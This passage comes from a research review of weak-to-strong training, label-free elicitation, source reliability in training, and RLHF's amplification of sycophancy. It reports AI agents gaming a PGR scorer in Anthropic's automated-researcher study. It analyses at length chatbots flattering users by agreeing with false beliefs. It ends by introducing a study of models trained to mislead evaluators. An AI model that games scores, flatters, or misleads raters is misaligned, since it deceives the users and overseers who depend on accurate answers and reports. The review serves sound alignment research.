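The first row also shows that a high PGR can mostly reflect what the student could do before training. Untrained, Qwen3-14B was already far more accurate than its teacher, and its PGR would have been 0.78, compared with 0.97 after training on random weak labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring progress from the untrained student instead of from the teacher. By their measure, random weak labels recovered 87% of the possible improvement for this student, but only 12% for OLMo2-13B.

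On chess, the Qwen student outperformed one trained on correct labels mostly because of which puzzles the method selected. Accuracy hardly changed, at 43.6%, when the official answers replaced the teacher's disputed moves on the same puzzles. Two thirds of the disputed moves also led to a forced win, so many of them were good moves.

Trust functions still need ground truth for some questions, and they work less well when the new task has a different format. This one would also be hard to use on people, because a developer can't read a person's internal activations and would have to rely on outward signs, such as past accuracy or response time. Uzunoğlu and colleagues leave noisy human labels to future work.

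In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) assess the student's knowledge instead of the teacher's. They train the student to estimate the probability that it can answer a question correctly, again using other questions with known answers. If the estimate is high, the student learns from its own answer. Otherwise it learns from the teacher's label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. The table shows accuracy, with PGR in brackets, when GPT-2 taught a model with 14 billion parameters.

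| Task | Teacher | Ordinary training | Confidence loss | Selective training | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 64.7% | 77.9% (0.46) | 82.2% (0.61) | 83.3% (0.65) | 93.4% |
| Questions about a passage | 64.9% | 65.9% (0.04) | 62.2% (−0.11) | 68.6% (0.15) | 89.9% |
| Everyday situations | 67.2% | 72.0% (0.21) | 73.4% (0.27) | 75.1% (0.35) | 89.7% |

The selective method did best on all three tasks, but on two of them most of the gap remained. On questions about a passage, the confidence loss made the student worse than its teacher, perhaps because it strengthened too many of the student's own wrong guesses. With a better teacher, a 1.8-billion-parameter model that was right 78.9% of the time on those questions, the selective method's PGR rose from 0.15 to 0.41.

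### Training without outside labels

A student model that already knows most of the answers may not need a teacher's labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), an algorithm that trains a model on labels the model generates itself.

ICM looks for a set of labels that fit together. Suppose the model has to judge four statements: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that cheating on a coding test is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. A statement and its reverse can't both be true. Of the remaining options, labelling honesty and correct code as more harmless fits a single familiar idea of harmlessness, so each label makes the other easier to predict.

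The algorithm gives a set of labels $D$ the score

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled examples}) - I(D)$$

where $P$ is the model's probability for label $y_i$ on example $x_i$, $I(D)$ counts contradictions and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. Trying every combination of labels would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give a few examples, typically eight, random labels.
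2. Pick another example, or one already labelled, and give it the label that the model finds most likely in light of the others.
3. Resolve any contradictions this creates by choosing the consistent labels with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if it raises the overall score. If it lowers the score, keep it only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.
5. Repeat, then train the model on the resulting labels.

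Wen and colleagues compared ICM with training on each benchmark's reference labels or, for chatbot answers, on labels from individual people.

| Task | Reference labels | Individual people's labels | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems | 78.1% | – | 77.0% |
| Telling true answers from common misconceptions | 92.0% | – | 90.9% |
| Choosing the better chatbot answer | – | 65.5% | 68.0% |
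| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | – | 79.7% |

On the blog posts, five people were right only 60% of the time, so the model clearly outperformed them. This is evidence that a model can have an ability its raters lack, and that developers can elicit it without the raters' labels. The win on chatbot answers is more modest because the test labels came from a majority vote of four people. It shows only that ICM predicted a group's verdict better than a model trained on one person's label per item.

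The result on misconceptions is more relevant to shared errors, because it uses questions that people often get wrong. The model sorted the answers almost as well without labels as with correct ones. However, the benchmark, TruthfulQA, had been public since 2021, and the researchers could not check whether the model had seen the answers in pretraining. They think such exposure is unlikely to explain their results as a whole, because they also trained an assistant on new data.

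That assistant was based on Claude 4 Sonnet. One version learnt from a reward model trained on 5,000 comparisons labelled by ICM, and the other from a reward model trained on the human labels Anthropic uses for its products. The two versions scored about the same on average. The ICM version was better at chat and safety but worse at maths and coding, where Wen and colleagues suspect the human labels were higher quality. The reward model for Claude 4 Opus scored both versions, so any errors it made would affect the comparison.

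ICM fails when the model has no basis for inferring what the developer wants. Wen and colleagues invented a rater who likes any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model to pick the better of two poems. The model did no better than chance. Knowledge of poetry would not reveal this preference, so someone would have to describe it or supply labels.

In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for methods like ICM. They argue that the information in the labels these methods generate comes from pretraining. If a set of answers is jointly predictable to a pretrained model, the model can also describe it compactly, and preferring compact descriptions is an old way to avoid fitting noise. Qiu and colleagues prove that, among methods of this kind, the best worst-case guarantee comes from starting with the closest available approximation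 to the process that produced the correct answers. They think that, for most tasks, this approximation is a pretrained language model.

Their theory also suggests that coherence might mislead when most of the pretraining text on a subject repeats the same myth, because a set of answers built around that myth may be just as coherent as the truth, or more so. The misconceptions in TruthfulQA evidently did not have this effect on a 70-billion-parameter model, but an 8-billion-parameter model did somewhat worse than it did with correct labels.

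### Letting models search for better methods

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an attempt to have AI agents improve weak-to-strong training. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their results. Their task was to train a 4-billion-parameter student using labels from a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher.

The main test was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. After five more days and about $18,000 of computing and model use, the agents' best method reached 0.97. The training data came from human preference datasets, including HelpSteer2, in which annotators often disagreed. So the ceiling on this task is largely what a student can learn from people's recorded preferences, and a PGR near 1 doesn't mean the student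 judged answers better than people do.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, give the technical details of several methods. One reached a PGR of 0.78 by treating the teacher as a noisy channel, meaning a source that sometimes garbles the right answer. It works as follows:

1. Before any training, ask the strong model which answer in each pair is better, using several wordings and both orders. The average of its replies gives an initial probability that each answer is better. The spread shows how stable its opinion is.
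2. For each pair, record the teacher's confidence, the strong model's average opinion, the stability of that opinion and whether the two models agree.
3. Use these details to estimate how often the teacher errs on pairs of this kind. The method chooses the error rates that make the teacher's actual labels most probable, given the strong model's initial opinions.
4. Combine the teacher's label with the strong model's initial probability using Bayes' rule, which gives the label less influence where the teacher seems unreliable.
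5. Make the resulting probabilities sharper or softer depending on how certain they are, then train the student on them.
6. Use the trained student's predictions to estimate the teacher's error rates again, recalculate the probabilities and retrain. The method does this twice.

The loop is a form of expectation-maximization, with the strong model's prediction taking the place of other raters' judgements. Suppose the strong model gives answer A an 80% chance of being better, but the teacher picks B. The table shows how the result of step 4 depends on the teacher's estimated reliability.

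| Chance the teacher picks B if B is better | Chance the teacher picks B if A is better | Resulting probability that A is better |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 31% |
| 60% | 30% | 67% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% |

A reliable teacher overturns the strong model's prediction, while one that picks at random has no effect on it. But if the two models tend to make the same mistake, the method overestimates the teacher's reliability, just as agreement between Ben and Cal made them look reliable.

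Several of the agents' other methods also use the strong model to check the weak model's labels. One method, which reached 0.75, keeps only the half of those labels that best match patterns in the strong model's representation of the examples.

There are good reasons to discount the headline figure of 0.97. The agents couldn't see the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked to a scorer that used those labels to calculate and return the PGR. Over hundreds of hours, this let them keep whatever scored well, including lucky results. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect turned the test data into tuning data. A developer who relies on raters because there is no ground truth would have no such scorer, so could not search for a method this way. The agents also sometimes gamed the score instead of solving the problem, although Anthropic detected and disqualified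 those entries.

Results on other tasks are better evidence. The agents' best method, with only its settings retuned, reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking maths and 0.47 on checking code. Their second-best method reached 0.75 on maths but made results on code worse. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the method's heavy reliance on the strong model's initial predictions, which were much less accurate on code.

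When researchers tried the noisy-channel method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system and data, accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The model's initial preferences between answers were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues think they may have asked for those preferences too crudely, since the model had to answer A or B immediately, without reasoning. Anthropic describes this method as the agents' most effective, but it scored 0.78 on the original task, well behind the 0.97 of their best method. Nobody has reported a production test of the higher-scoring method.

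### Whether weak models err as people do

In most of these experiments no person labels anything, so their relevance to raters depends on how similar the two kinds of mistakes are.

Weak models are a more realistic substitute for human raters than randomly flipped labels. Their mistakes depend on the question, as people's do, and repeating the question doesn't remove them. Burns and colleagues point out that this makes such errors much harder to correct than uniform noise. Weak models and people also tend to do worse on difficult questions. The theory of misfit applies whether the teacher is a person or a model, so a student that cannot easily reproduce a rater's mistakes should improve on that rater for the same reason that it improves on a weak model.

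However, a large language model may reproduce human mistakes more easily than a tiny model's, because it has read so much human writing and has had much less reason to learn how a tiny model goes wrong. Burns and colleagues raise this as a limitation of their own design. Charikar and colleagues' theorem guarantees little improvement when a student can fit its raters' misconceptions closely, because its misfit is then small. The same concern applies if raters consistently reward flattery.

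Researchers had first trained most of the weak teachers on correct labels, an advantage that many raters lack, so the teachers' remaining mistakes came mainly from a lack of ability. A partisan rater may instead get easy political questions wrong with full confidence. Methods that look for mistakes in low-confidence answers or difficult questions would probably miss these.

Burns and colleagues also raise the concern that the students had already seen human-level answers in pretraining, which makes the experiments easier than supervising systems that exceed all human knowledge. This matters less for whether a model can outperform its raters today, because on many contested claims someone has already published the correct answer. A model that recovers it from pretraining despite bad labels has done what a developer would want. However, the pretraining text usually contains the false answer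 as well.

A more direct test would train the same student on labels from people and from small models that were right equally often. The results could differ even at equal accuracy, because the ICM study found that its own labels trained a model much better than labels with the same number of random errors. Burns and colleagues suggest having eight- or nine-year-old children label the data. The ICM study gave a model labels for 48 pairs of blog posts from people who were bad at the task, and these did not bring out the ability that correct labels did. But the people's labels were right only 53.8% of the time, so they carried almost no information about the task, whatever kind of mistakes the people had made.

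## Controlled training on reliable and unreliable sources

Pretraining text contains both true and false answers, and nobody labels which documents are accurate. To test whether a model can learn which statements to rely on from prediction alone, researchers have trained models on synthetic text, controlling how often each source is right.

### Random tags as sources

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia on facts about 4,000 famous people. They replaced the people's names with random aliases and wrote definitions linking each alias to a name. For example, "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" means that, according to a source called qwerty, xyz is Cleopatra. The source's name, or tag, is a random string, so nothing in the model's earlier training could make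 one source seem more reliable than another.

The training had two stages:

1. The model read definitions of about 1,000 aliases from a reliable source and 1,000 from an unreliable one. Separate documents contained questions and answers about the same aliases. If the reliable source said that xyz was Cleopatra, the answers described a queen. If the unreliable source said that abc was Socrates, the answers described somebody else, who might have lived in the UK.
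2. The model read definitions of new aliases from both sources, this time with no questions and answers to show whether they were right.

The researchers then asked about the new aliases and counted an answer as correct if it fitted the definition, whichever source had supplied it. The model gave more correct answers about aliases that the reliable source had defined. The first stage had therefore changed how much the model absorbed from each source in the second. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because the model learnt something about how to learn from ordinary training alone. Nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for treating the sources differently, and it predicted the text of both kinds of definition equally well.

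The effect held up over 20 runs, but the researchers describe it as "small but significant". It became noticeable at about one billion parameters and grew with model size. The researchers expected this growth, because a model can only detect that a definition conflicts with the answers if it has already learned, for example, that Socrates did not live in the UK. Pretraining isn't essential, though, since a much smaller model trained from scratch on a number puzzle showed a weak version of the effect, as did an image network.

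When the researchers asked for names directly ("What is the name of xyz?"), the gap between the reliable and unreliable sources widened, but the model did best on definitions with a third tag that it had never seen before. One would expect an unknown source to fall somewhere between a proven source and a discredited one, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they are unsure how to explain this result. When they merged the two stages into one, the model absorbed the reliable source's definitions most, as expected. The experiment is good evidence that a bad record reduces a source's influence, but it is less clear whether a good record increases it.

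The researchers also varied how reliable the tags were. When a source was right half the time, its tag made no difference. When the reliable source was correct for 95% of its aliases and the unreliable one for only 5%, the model absorbed the reliable source's false definitions more than the unreliable source's true ones. This happened even though questions and answers in the same training data contradicted the false definitions and supported the true ones. A source's overall reliability could therefore outweigh direct evidence about a particular statement.

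It is still unclear why this happens. One explanation concerns gradients, the directions in which training adjusts a model's parameters. After the first stage, the adjustment for a reliable definition was more closely aligned with the adjustment for the matching questions, so learning the definition also changed the model's answers. The effect weakened when the model learnt from more examples at a time, which fits this explanation, but the model's general performance also fell. The researchers also tested whether the model looks up a definition's tag when it answers, but they could not recover the tag from the model's internal activity. This suggests that the difference arises while the model is learning.

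A source is "reliable" here if its statements help predict other text in the training data. This is the same as being truthful only when that other text is mostly true. If the answers in the first stage had repeated a myth, the source that shared the myth would have gained influence. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings could support a bad source in this way.

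### Clues from style and from neighbouring statements

Web pages don't carry such tags, but their style may also indicate reliability. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, trained models on texts that contradicted each other. The models learnt faster from formal texts with few spelling mistakes and tended to favour their claims when texts conflicted, and larger models did so more clearly. The researchers attribute this to agreement with the majority of the data. They could create or remove a preference by changing how often texts with a given feature agreed with the rest. A model that learns this way will do well as long as careful writers are usually right, but it would also favour well-edited falsehoods.

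*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023), by Nitish Joshi and colleagues, proposes that models group writers with shared features into "personas", some more truthful than others. If a model has learnt that encyclopedia entries and medical leaflets tend to be right about the same things, it could treat a new claim in that style as probably true, even on a subject where it has seen little from either. The paper reports evidence for this in language models and in an artificial setting.

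Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, build on this idea but remove the stylistic clues. They start from the hypothesis that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat. A model that recognises the first claim as false can therefore predict the second better.

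To test this, they created a toy world in which each text contains two facts, such as the capital of France followed by Churchill's nationality. With probability $\rho$ both facts are correct. Otherwise, the generator replaces both answers with random ones. A model that ignores the first fact can do no better than to give the correct second answer a probability of

$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{|\mathcal{A}|}$$

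where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible answers. A model that checks the first fact can do better, because it can be confident after a true statement and spread its probability widely after a false one. If there are many possible answers, checking reduces the average prediction loss by nearly

$$H(\rho) = -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho)\log_2 (1-\rho)$$

bits. This is 1 bit if half the texts are true, 0.72 if 80% are true and 0.08 if 99% are true. So the incentive to detect falsehood is strongest when truth and falsehood are equally common, and it nearly disappears when almost everything is true.

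Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer model on text that was 99% true. It memorised the facts within 1,000 training batches and at first gave the correct second answer with near certainty, even after a false first statement. After about 7,500 batches, true and false texts became separable by a simple classifier reading the model's internal activity. At roughly the same time, the model became less confident after a false statement. This separation emerged later when 99.9% of the text was true, and never emerged in this model when all of it was true.

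The researchers traced how the model did this. It retrieves the answer it has memorised for a subject and subtracts the answer in the text. If the two match, they largely cancel and leave a weaker signal. A later step rescales all signals to the same overall size, which makes the next prediction sharper after a match than after a mismatch. "Truth" here therefore means agreement with the answer that appeared most often in the model's training data. If a myth is more common than the fact, the same calculation would mark the fact as false.

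Models trained on ordinary text behave in some of the ways this theory predicts. In Llama-3-8B, a simple classifier had over 95% accuracy at separating true from false statements about the languages people speak. But the correct answer to a question was about four and a half times less likely after two false statements than after two true ones. The model seems to predict more false statements after false ones, which is what we would expect if its task is to predict text. Shifting the model's internal activity towards the average for true statements made the correct answer more likely again.

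A model may therefore encode internally that a statement is false and still follow it with more false statements. A developer who wants accurate answers has to extract that internal information, as the label-free method in the previous section tries to do.

Ravfogel and colleagues also examined Pythia-6.9B at different points in its training. Its factual knowledge and the separation between true and false contexts grew together, and the second phase was less distinct than in the toy model. They found no evidence that the rescaling step produced the separation in Pythia, and they present their mechanism as one possible route among others.

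The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weak. The researchers used labels from 2,913 news articles, in which annotators had marked about 2% of events as certainly false. Two events from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as expected by chance. However, such labels generally record whether an article presents an event as having happened. An accurate report that nobody died would therefore contain an event labelled false, so the clustering may have little to do with unreliable writers.

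### Random errors and a consistent false rule

In Ravfogel and colleagues' toy world, the false answers are random. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026), a single-author preprint, tests how much this randomness matters. Krestnikov trained models from scratch on 5,000 maths problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one, so a model could not identify the right answer just from how often it appeared. The wrong solutions contained random errors in one version and followed a single false rule for each type of problem in the other.

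Researchers usually test such models by measuring how often the correct solution gets a higher probability than one wrong solution. Krestnikov shows that this pairwise test is misleading when errors can take many forms. In his data, problems had an average of 12 possible wrong solutions. Suppose a model has learnt that half of all solutions are wrong, but not which error goes with which problem. It gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each of 12 wrong ones about 4%. The correct solution then wins every pairwise comparison, even though the wrong solutions together are just as probable.

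His alternative adds up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that the error generator could have produced:

$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training data scores exactly 50%, however many forms the errors take. The table compares the two tests. Its last column covers only problems whose correct and wrong solutions were the same length, because models tend to give shorter text a higher probability.

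| Model size (parameters) | Random errors, pairwise test | Random errors, share | One false rule, share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 49.3% |

When errors were random, the largest of these models assigned 59% of the probability to the correct solution. That is 9 points more than frequency alone would predict, whereas the pairwise test suggests an advantage of 37 points. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, the model did not favour the correct solution.

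Small models assign some probability to solutions that never appeared in training, which could hide a weak preference for the truth. Their low shares therefore don't mean that they preferred errors. Even when Krestnikov trained the models on related problems with no errors, the smallest gave the correct solution a probability of only 64%, compared with 99.7% for the largest. On a second set of problems, in which each problem appeared with either a correct or a wrong solution, the preference was visible from 12 million parameters and again reached 59% at 86 million.

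Random errors had less influence than their frequency would suggest, even when they were in the majority. With four wrong solutions for every correct one, frequency alone would give the correct solution 20%, but the 86-million-parameter model gave it 36%. Models favoured a consistent false rule more often than its frequency would suggest, in 72% of comparisons when it made up 60% of the solutions and in 90% when it made up 80%. The pairwise test is fair here because there is only one wrong solution to compare.

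The pairwise test may exaggerate a model's preference for the truth, but it does detect a practical benefit of scattered errors. If a model always gives its most likely answer, the right answer tends to beat wrong ones that split the probability among themselves, as with Abreu and colleagues' simulated experts. Krestnikov's largest model, writing its own solutions this way, solved 52.8% of problems after training on random errors and 35.5% after training on the consistent rule.

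He withdrew three claims from an earlier version of the paper:

- He had argued that a model rejects a false system more strongly the more information it takes to describe. In his main evidence, moving from one false rule to two raised the pairwise score from 47% to 79%. The correct solution's share hardly changed, at 47.9% and 47.8%, so the gain came from splitting the wrong answers.
- He had reported that models slightly preferred consistent errors to the truth. Those wrong solutions were shorter, and the difference mostly disappeared when he compared solutions of equal length.
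- He had claimed that the preference for truth over random errors appeared in models of every size.

Whether the model can predict the error does seem to matter. In a later experiment, Krestnikov trained models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters on sums with wrong answers. When the errors were random, the correct answer's share was 55–57%. With one false rule, it was about 50%. When the size of the error depended on the last digit of one of the numbers, a pattern the models could learn, the share fell to 43–45%. The correct answer still had a higher probability than the wrong answer that the pattern produced. Krestnikov cannot tell whether the models moved towards the false system or their arithmetic predictions just became less certain.

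A model can still favour the correct solution when the errors in its training data are consistent. In one experiment, a single false rule corrupted only the first multiplication and left the rest of the working correct. The correct solution still received 55.6% of the probability, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this.

He also altered 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs by replacing names throughout, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text did not prefer the originals. These models had read nothing else, so they had no independent way to learn that Paris is in France.

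### Conflicting sources in the prompt

These experiments concern what a model learns in training, but a chatbot that searches the web also has to choose between sources when it answers. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested this choice in 13 openly available models released in 2024 and 2025, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model two tables about a fictional person, building or event that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and asked which detail was right. They then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how much this changed the probabilities the model gave each answer. Because the facts and sources were both fictional, the models could not rely on prior knowledge of either.

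All the models gave more weight to a table with a source than to one without. When both tables had sources, the models generally favoured government agencies, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

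Repetition could reverse this ranking. The table shows how far each change moved the models' average preference when a government agency contradicted information from social media.

| How the social media information appeared | Average shift in preference | Source that the models then favoured |
|---|---|---|
| The same table twice, from one user | 30 points | Social media |
| The same table twice, from two users | 34 points | Social media |
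| One table, with two users named as its source | 6 points | Government |

Repeated text swayed the models even when it all came from one person, though repeating one witness's statement adds no evidence. Adding a second name to a single table hardly affected them, even though a second independent witness is evidence.

Instructing the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues then trained one small model, Gemma-3-4B, to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice. This training, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79% and kept most of the model's original preferences. It did not teach the model which sources deserve belief. The researchers avoid saying which ranking is right. Because the two invented facts were equally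 plausible, the best answer would often have been that the question can't be settled, but most of the models rarely chose that option when they had it.

Other tests suggest that models make poor use of reliability information even when they have it. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), models were told in the prompt that a predictor was right 25% of the time on four-option questions, which is no better than guessing. Gemma and Qwen models still moved towards the predictor's answer, even when the stated accuracy was 0%, which should have ruled that answer out.

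Models differ in how much a source's stated accuracy affects their susceptibility to its wrong hints. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) gave models wrong hints from a source that it described as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. As the stated accuracy rose from 20% to 90%, its measure of susceptibility rose from 1.3% to 58.6% for a Gemma model but stayed between 7% and 10% for GPT-5.4. Neither pattern is necessarily a mistake, because it can be reasonable to follow a source that is supposedly right 90% of the time.

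In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed their answers slightly more for popular sources than for reliable ones, and the effect of reliability was close to zero. Yet the models' own ratings of the sources' reliability correlated at 0.41 with independent ratings. Larger and newer models were better at distinguishing true claims from false ones but no better at using source reliability. *The SMeL Test* (2025) found that untrustworthy sources in the prompt influenced models' summaries even when the models had instructions to ignore them.

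### From toy text to real text

A model can discount scattered falsehoods because they do little to help it predict text. The unreliable source's definitions did not match the answers elsewhere, and random arithmetic mistakes did not help predict the answer to the next problem. But a consistent false rule is as useful for prediction as a true one. The same distinction between random and shared errors limits voting, although here the model learns from text instead of combining votes.

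A popular myth resembles the consistent rule. People repeat it in nearly the same words, which in a prompt is enough to outweigh a better source, and they may repeat it in well-edited articles. But nothing else in Krestnikov's text bore on whether his false rules were true, whereas the belief that antibiotics cure colds conflicts with a great deal of writing about bacteria and viruses. A large model might use that conflict to reject the myth, but experiments on models trained from scratch on sums cannot show whether it would.

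Political falsehoods may be harder for a model to tell from the truth. In Ravfogel and colleagues' toy world, knowing one false statement doesn't help predict the next, though they acknowledge that real false claims are more restricted. If two political camps each have their own set of false beliefs, one false claim from a camp makes that camp's other claims easier to predict. Inferring which camp a writer belongs to might then be most useful to a model, but this would coincide with the truth only on subjects where one camp is right and the other wrong.

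The toy sources are also simpler than real ones. Each of Krasheninnikov and colleagues' sources was equally reliable on every subject, but a newspaper may be accurate about football and inaccurate about medicine. They tested only artificial datasets and name real training data as an important next step. Krestnikov's largest model had about 3 billion parameters, and he makes no claims about commercial systems.

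Raters' choices usually come with less information about their source than web pages do. A page has a style, an address and often an author, any of which can act as a tag identifying the source. Developers commonly train a reward model on pairs of answers without including who made each choice. The model therefore can't learn which raters are usually right, and has to assess each label from the two answers and what it already knows.

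## Studies of preference training when raters err in the same direction

When most raters err in the same direction, a reward model learns the error, and training a chatbot on that reward model can make the error more common than it was among the raters. The best-studied example is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users or please them even when this makes their answers less accurate.

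### How training amplifies a shared error

An equivalent form of the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference in reward, through the logistic function $\sigma$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose a user insists that antibiotics cure colds. One answer corrects the user and another agrees. The correct answer scores 0.5 higher on quality, so raters who judged only quality would choose it 62% of the time. But these raters also add 1.0 for agreeing with the user. This puts the answer that agrees ahead by 0.5, so they choose it 62% of the time.

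A reward model that fits these choices exactly always scores the flattering answer higher. A chatbot trained only to maximise reward would therefore give that answer nearly always. The raters chose the correct answer 38% of the time, so the chatbot would be less accurate than they were.

Developers usually limit this effect by penalising the chatbot for moving too far from the model it started as. With this penalty, the ideal result of training gives each answer $y$ a probability of

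$$\pi_\beta(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting model's probability for that answer and $\beta$ measures how strongly training pushes towards reward. The table shows the result for a model that starts by giving each of the two answers half the time.

| Strength of training ($\beta$) | Flattering answers if raters add 1.0 for agreement | Flattering answers if raters judge only quality |
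|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 62% | 38% |
| 4 | 88% | 12% |
| 10 | 99% | 1% |

The last column shows why strong training is attractive. Occasional random mistakes by raters shrink the gap in reward but leave the correct answer ahead, so strong training still removes nearly all the wrong answers. But strong training also entrenches the errors that raters share.

Best-of-N sampling, which Wu used, keeps the highest-scoring of several answers and has a similar effect without further training. If only 20% of a chatbot's drafts are flattering but the reward model always scores flattering drafts higher, the highest-scoring of 16 drafts will be flattering 97% of the time.

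### The condition for amplification

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes a model more sycophantic. If a share $p$ of the starting model's answers agree with a user's false belief, training changes that share by

$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

Here $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the answers that agree, $m_0$ is its average over those that correct the user, and $Z$ is its average over all answers. Sycophancy therefore increases when $m_1 > m_0$. Under light training, this condition roughly means that agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones.

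The change is close to zero if the starting model almost never agrees with false beliefs. Shapira and colleagues infer that a model's confidence in its own knowledge protects it, but this depends on how strong the training is. In the example above, a model that starts with 1% flattering answers reaches only 1.6% when $\beta$ is 1, but 60% when $\beta$ is 10.

Whether training makes a chatbot more or less sycophantic can also depend on how strong the training is. Suppose the chatbot can give ten flattering answers or a correction. Raters prefer each of nine flattering answers to the correction 55% of the time, but prefer the tenth, which grovels, only 5% of the time. Bradley–Terry works in log odds, so the tenth answer's large disadvantage outweighs the small advantages of the other nine, and the flattering answers have a lower average reward than the correction. Very light training would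 therefore make the chatbot slightly less sycophantic. Stronger training would make it more sycophantic, because the chatbot would stop giving the grovelling answer and favour the other nine.

This bias favours whatever the user already believes, so collecting prompts from both sides of a political dispute doesn't cancel it. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may have this bias because an answer that agrees seems more supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. They expect shared mistakes to matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, but they have not tested this.

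### Sycophancy in preference data

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provides the main early evidence that raters reward agreement. The study used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of Anthropic-HH on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. A simple statistical model then predicted from these features which answer the rater had chosen. It was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

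Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of raters' preferences, although raters also rewarded truthfulness. No single feature changed the chance that raters would prefer an answer by more than about 6 percentage points. Starting from an even split, 6 points corresponds to a difference in reward of about 0.24, a quarter of the bonus in the example above. A bias of this size would change which answer earns the higher reward only when the two are already close, but strong training could make the model choose the flattering answer in nearly all of those cases.

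Sharma and colleagues also tested 266 misconceptions. In each case, a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment, and the reward model used to train Claude 2 scored possible replies. It scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply scored higher 45% of the time. Online workers, who could not check facts on the internet, also tended to prefer explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

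This test was deliberately severe, because the researchers picked each sycophantic reply as the best of 4,096 drafts. It shows what raters and reward models may accept from a very persuasive chatbot, but it is little evidence of how often an ordinary one would mislead them.

Using Claude 2's reward model to choose the best of up to 32 ordinary drafts reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy measured. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model increasingly tailored its feedback to users' preferences and repeated their mistakes. Some sycophancy was present before this stage, so earlier training probably contributed too.

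### What reward models favour

Shapira and colleagues measured the bias in public reward models. For each question in which a user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that did not. On about 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average reward. Best-of-N then made agreement more common on these prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. A chatbot was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before it.

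The 30–40% figure means that the reward models favoured flattery on a large minority of false beliefs but correction on most of them. This is more informative than the finding that selecting replies by reward favours the kind with the higher reward, which isn't surprising. The researchers had instructed a model to write both kinds of reply, though, so the share could be different for replies a chatbot writes unprompted.

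Shapira and colleagues also cite some evidence from deployed products, a 2025 account from OpenAI that attributes a decline in a model's behaviour to giving too much weight to short-term preference signals. Users may reward flattery more than paid raters do, because users are the ones being flattered.

### A disputed experiment on misleading evaluators

Raters may share blind spots as well as a taste for agreement. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training would exploit them. They used two tasks:

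- In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. One reward model had learnt from people's judgements of such arguments, and another from general chatbot preferences.
- In the programming task, another 7-billion-parameter model wrote code. It earned a reward if the code passed the two simplest tests, which imitated the quick checks that people tend to make.

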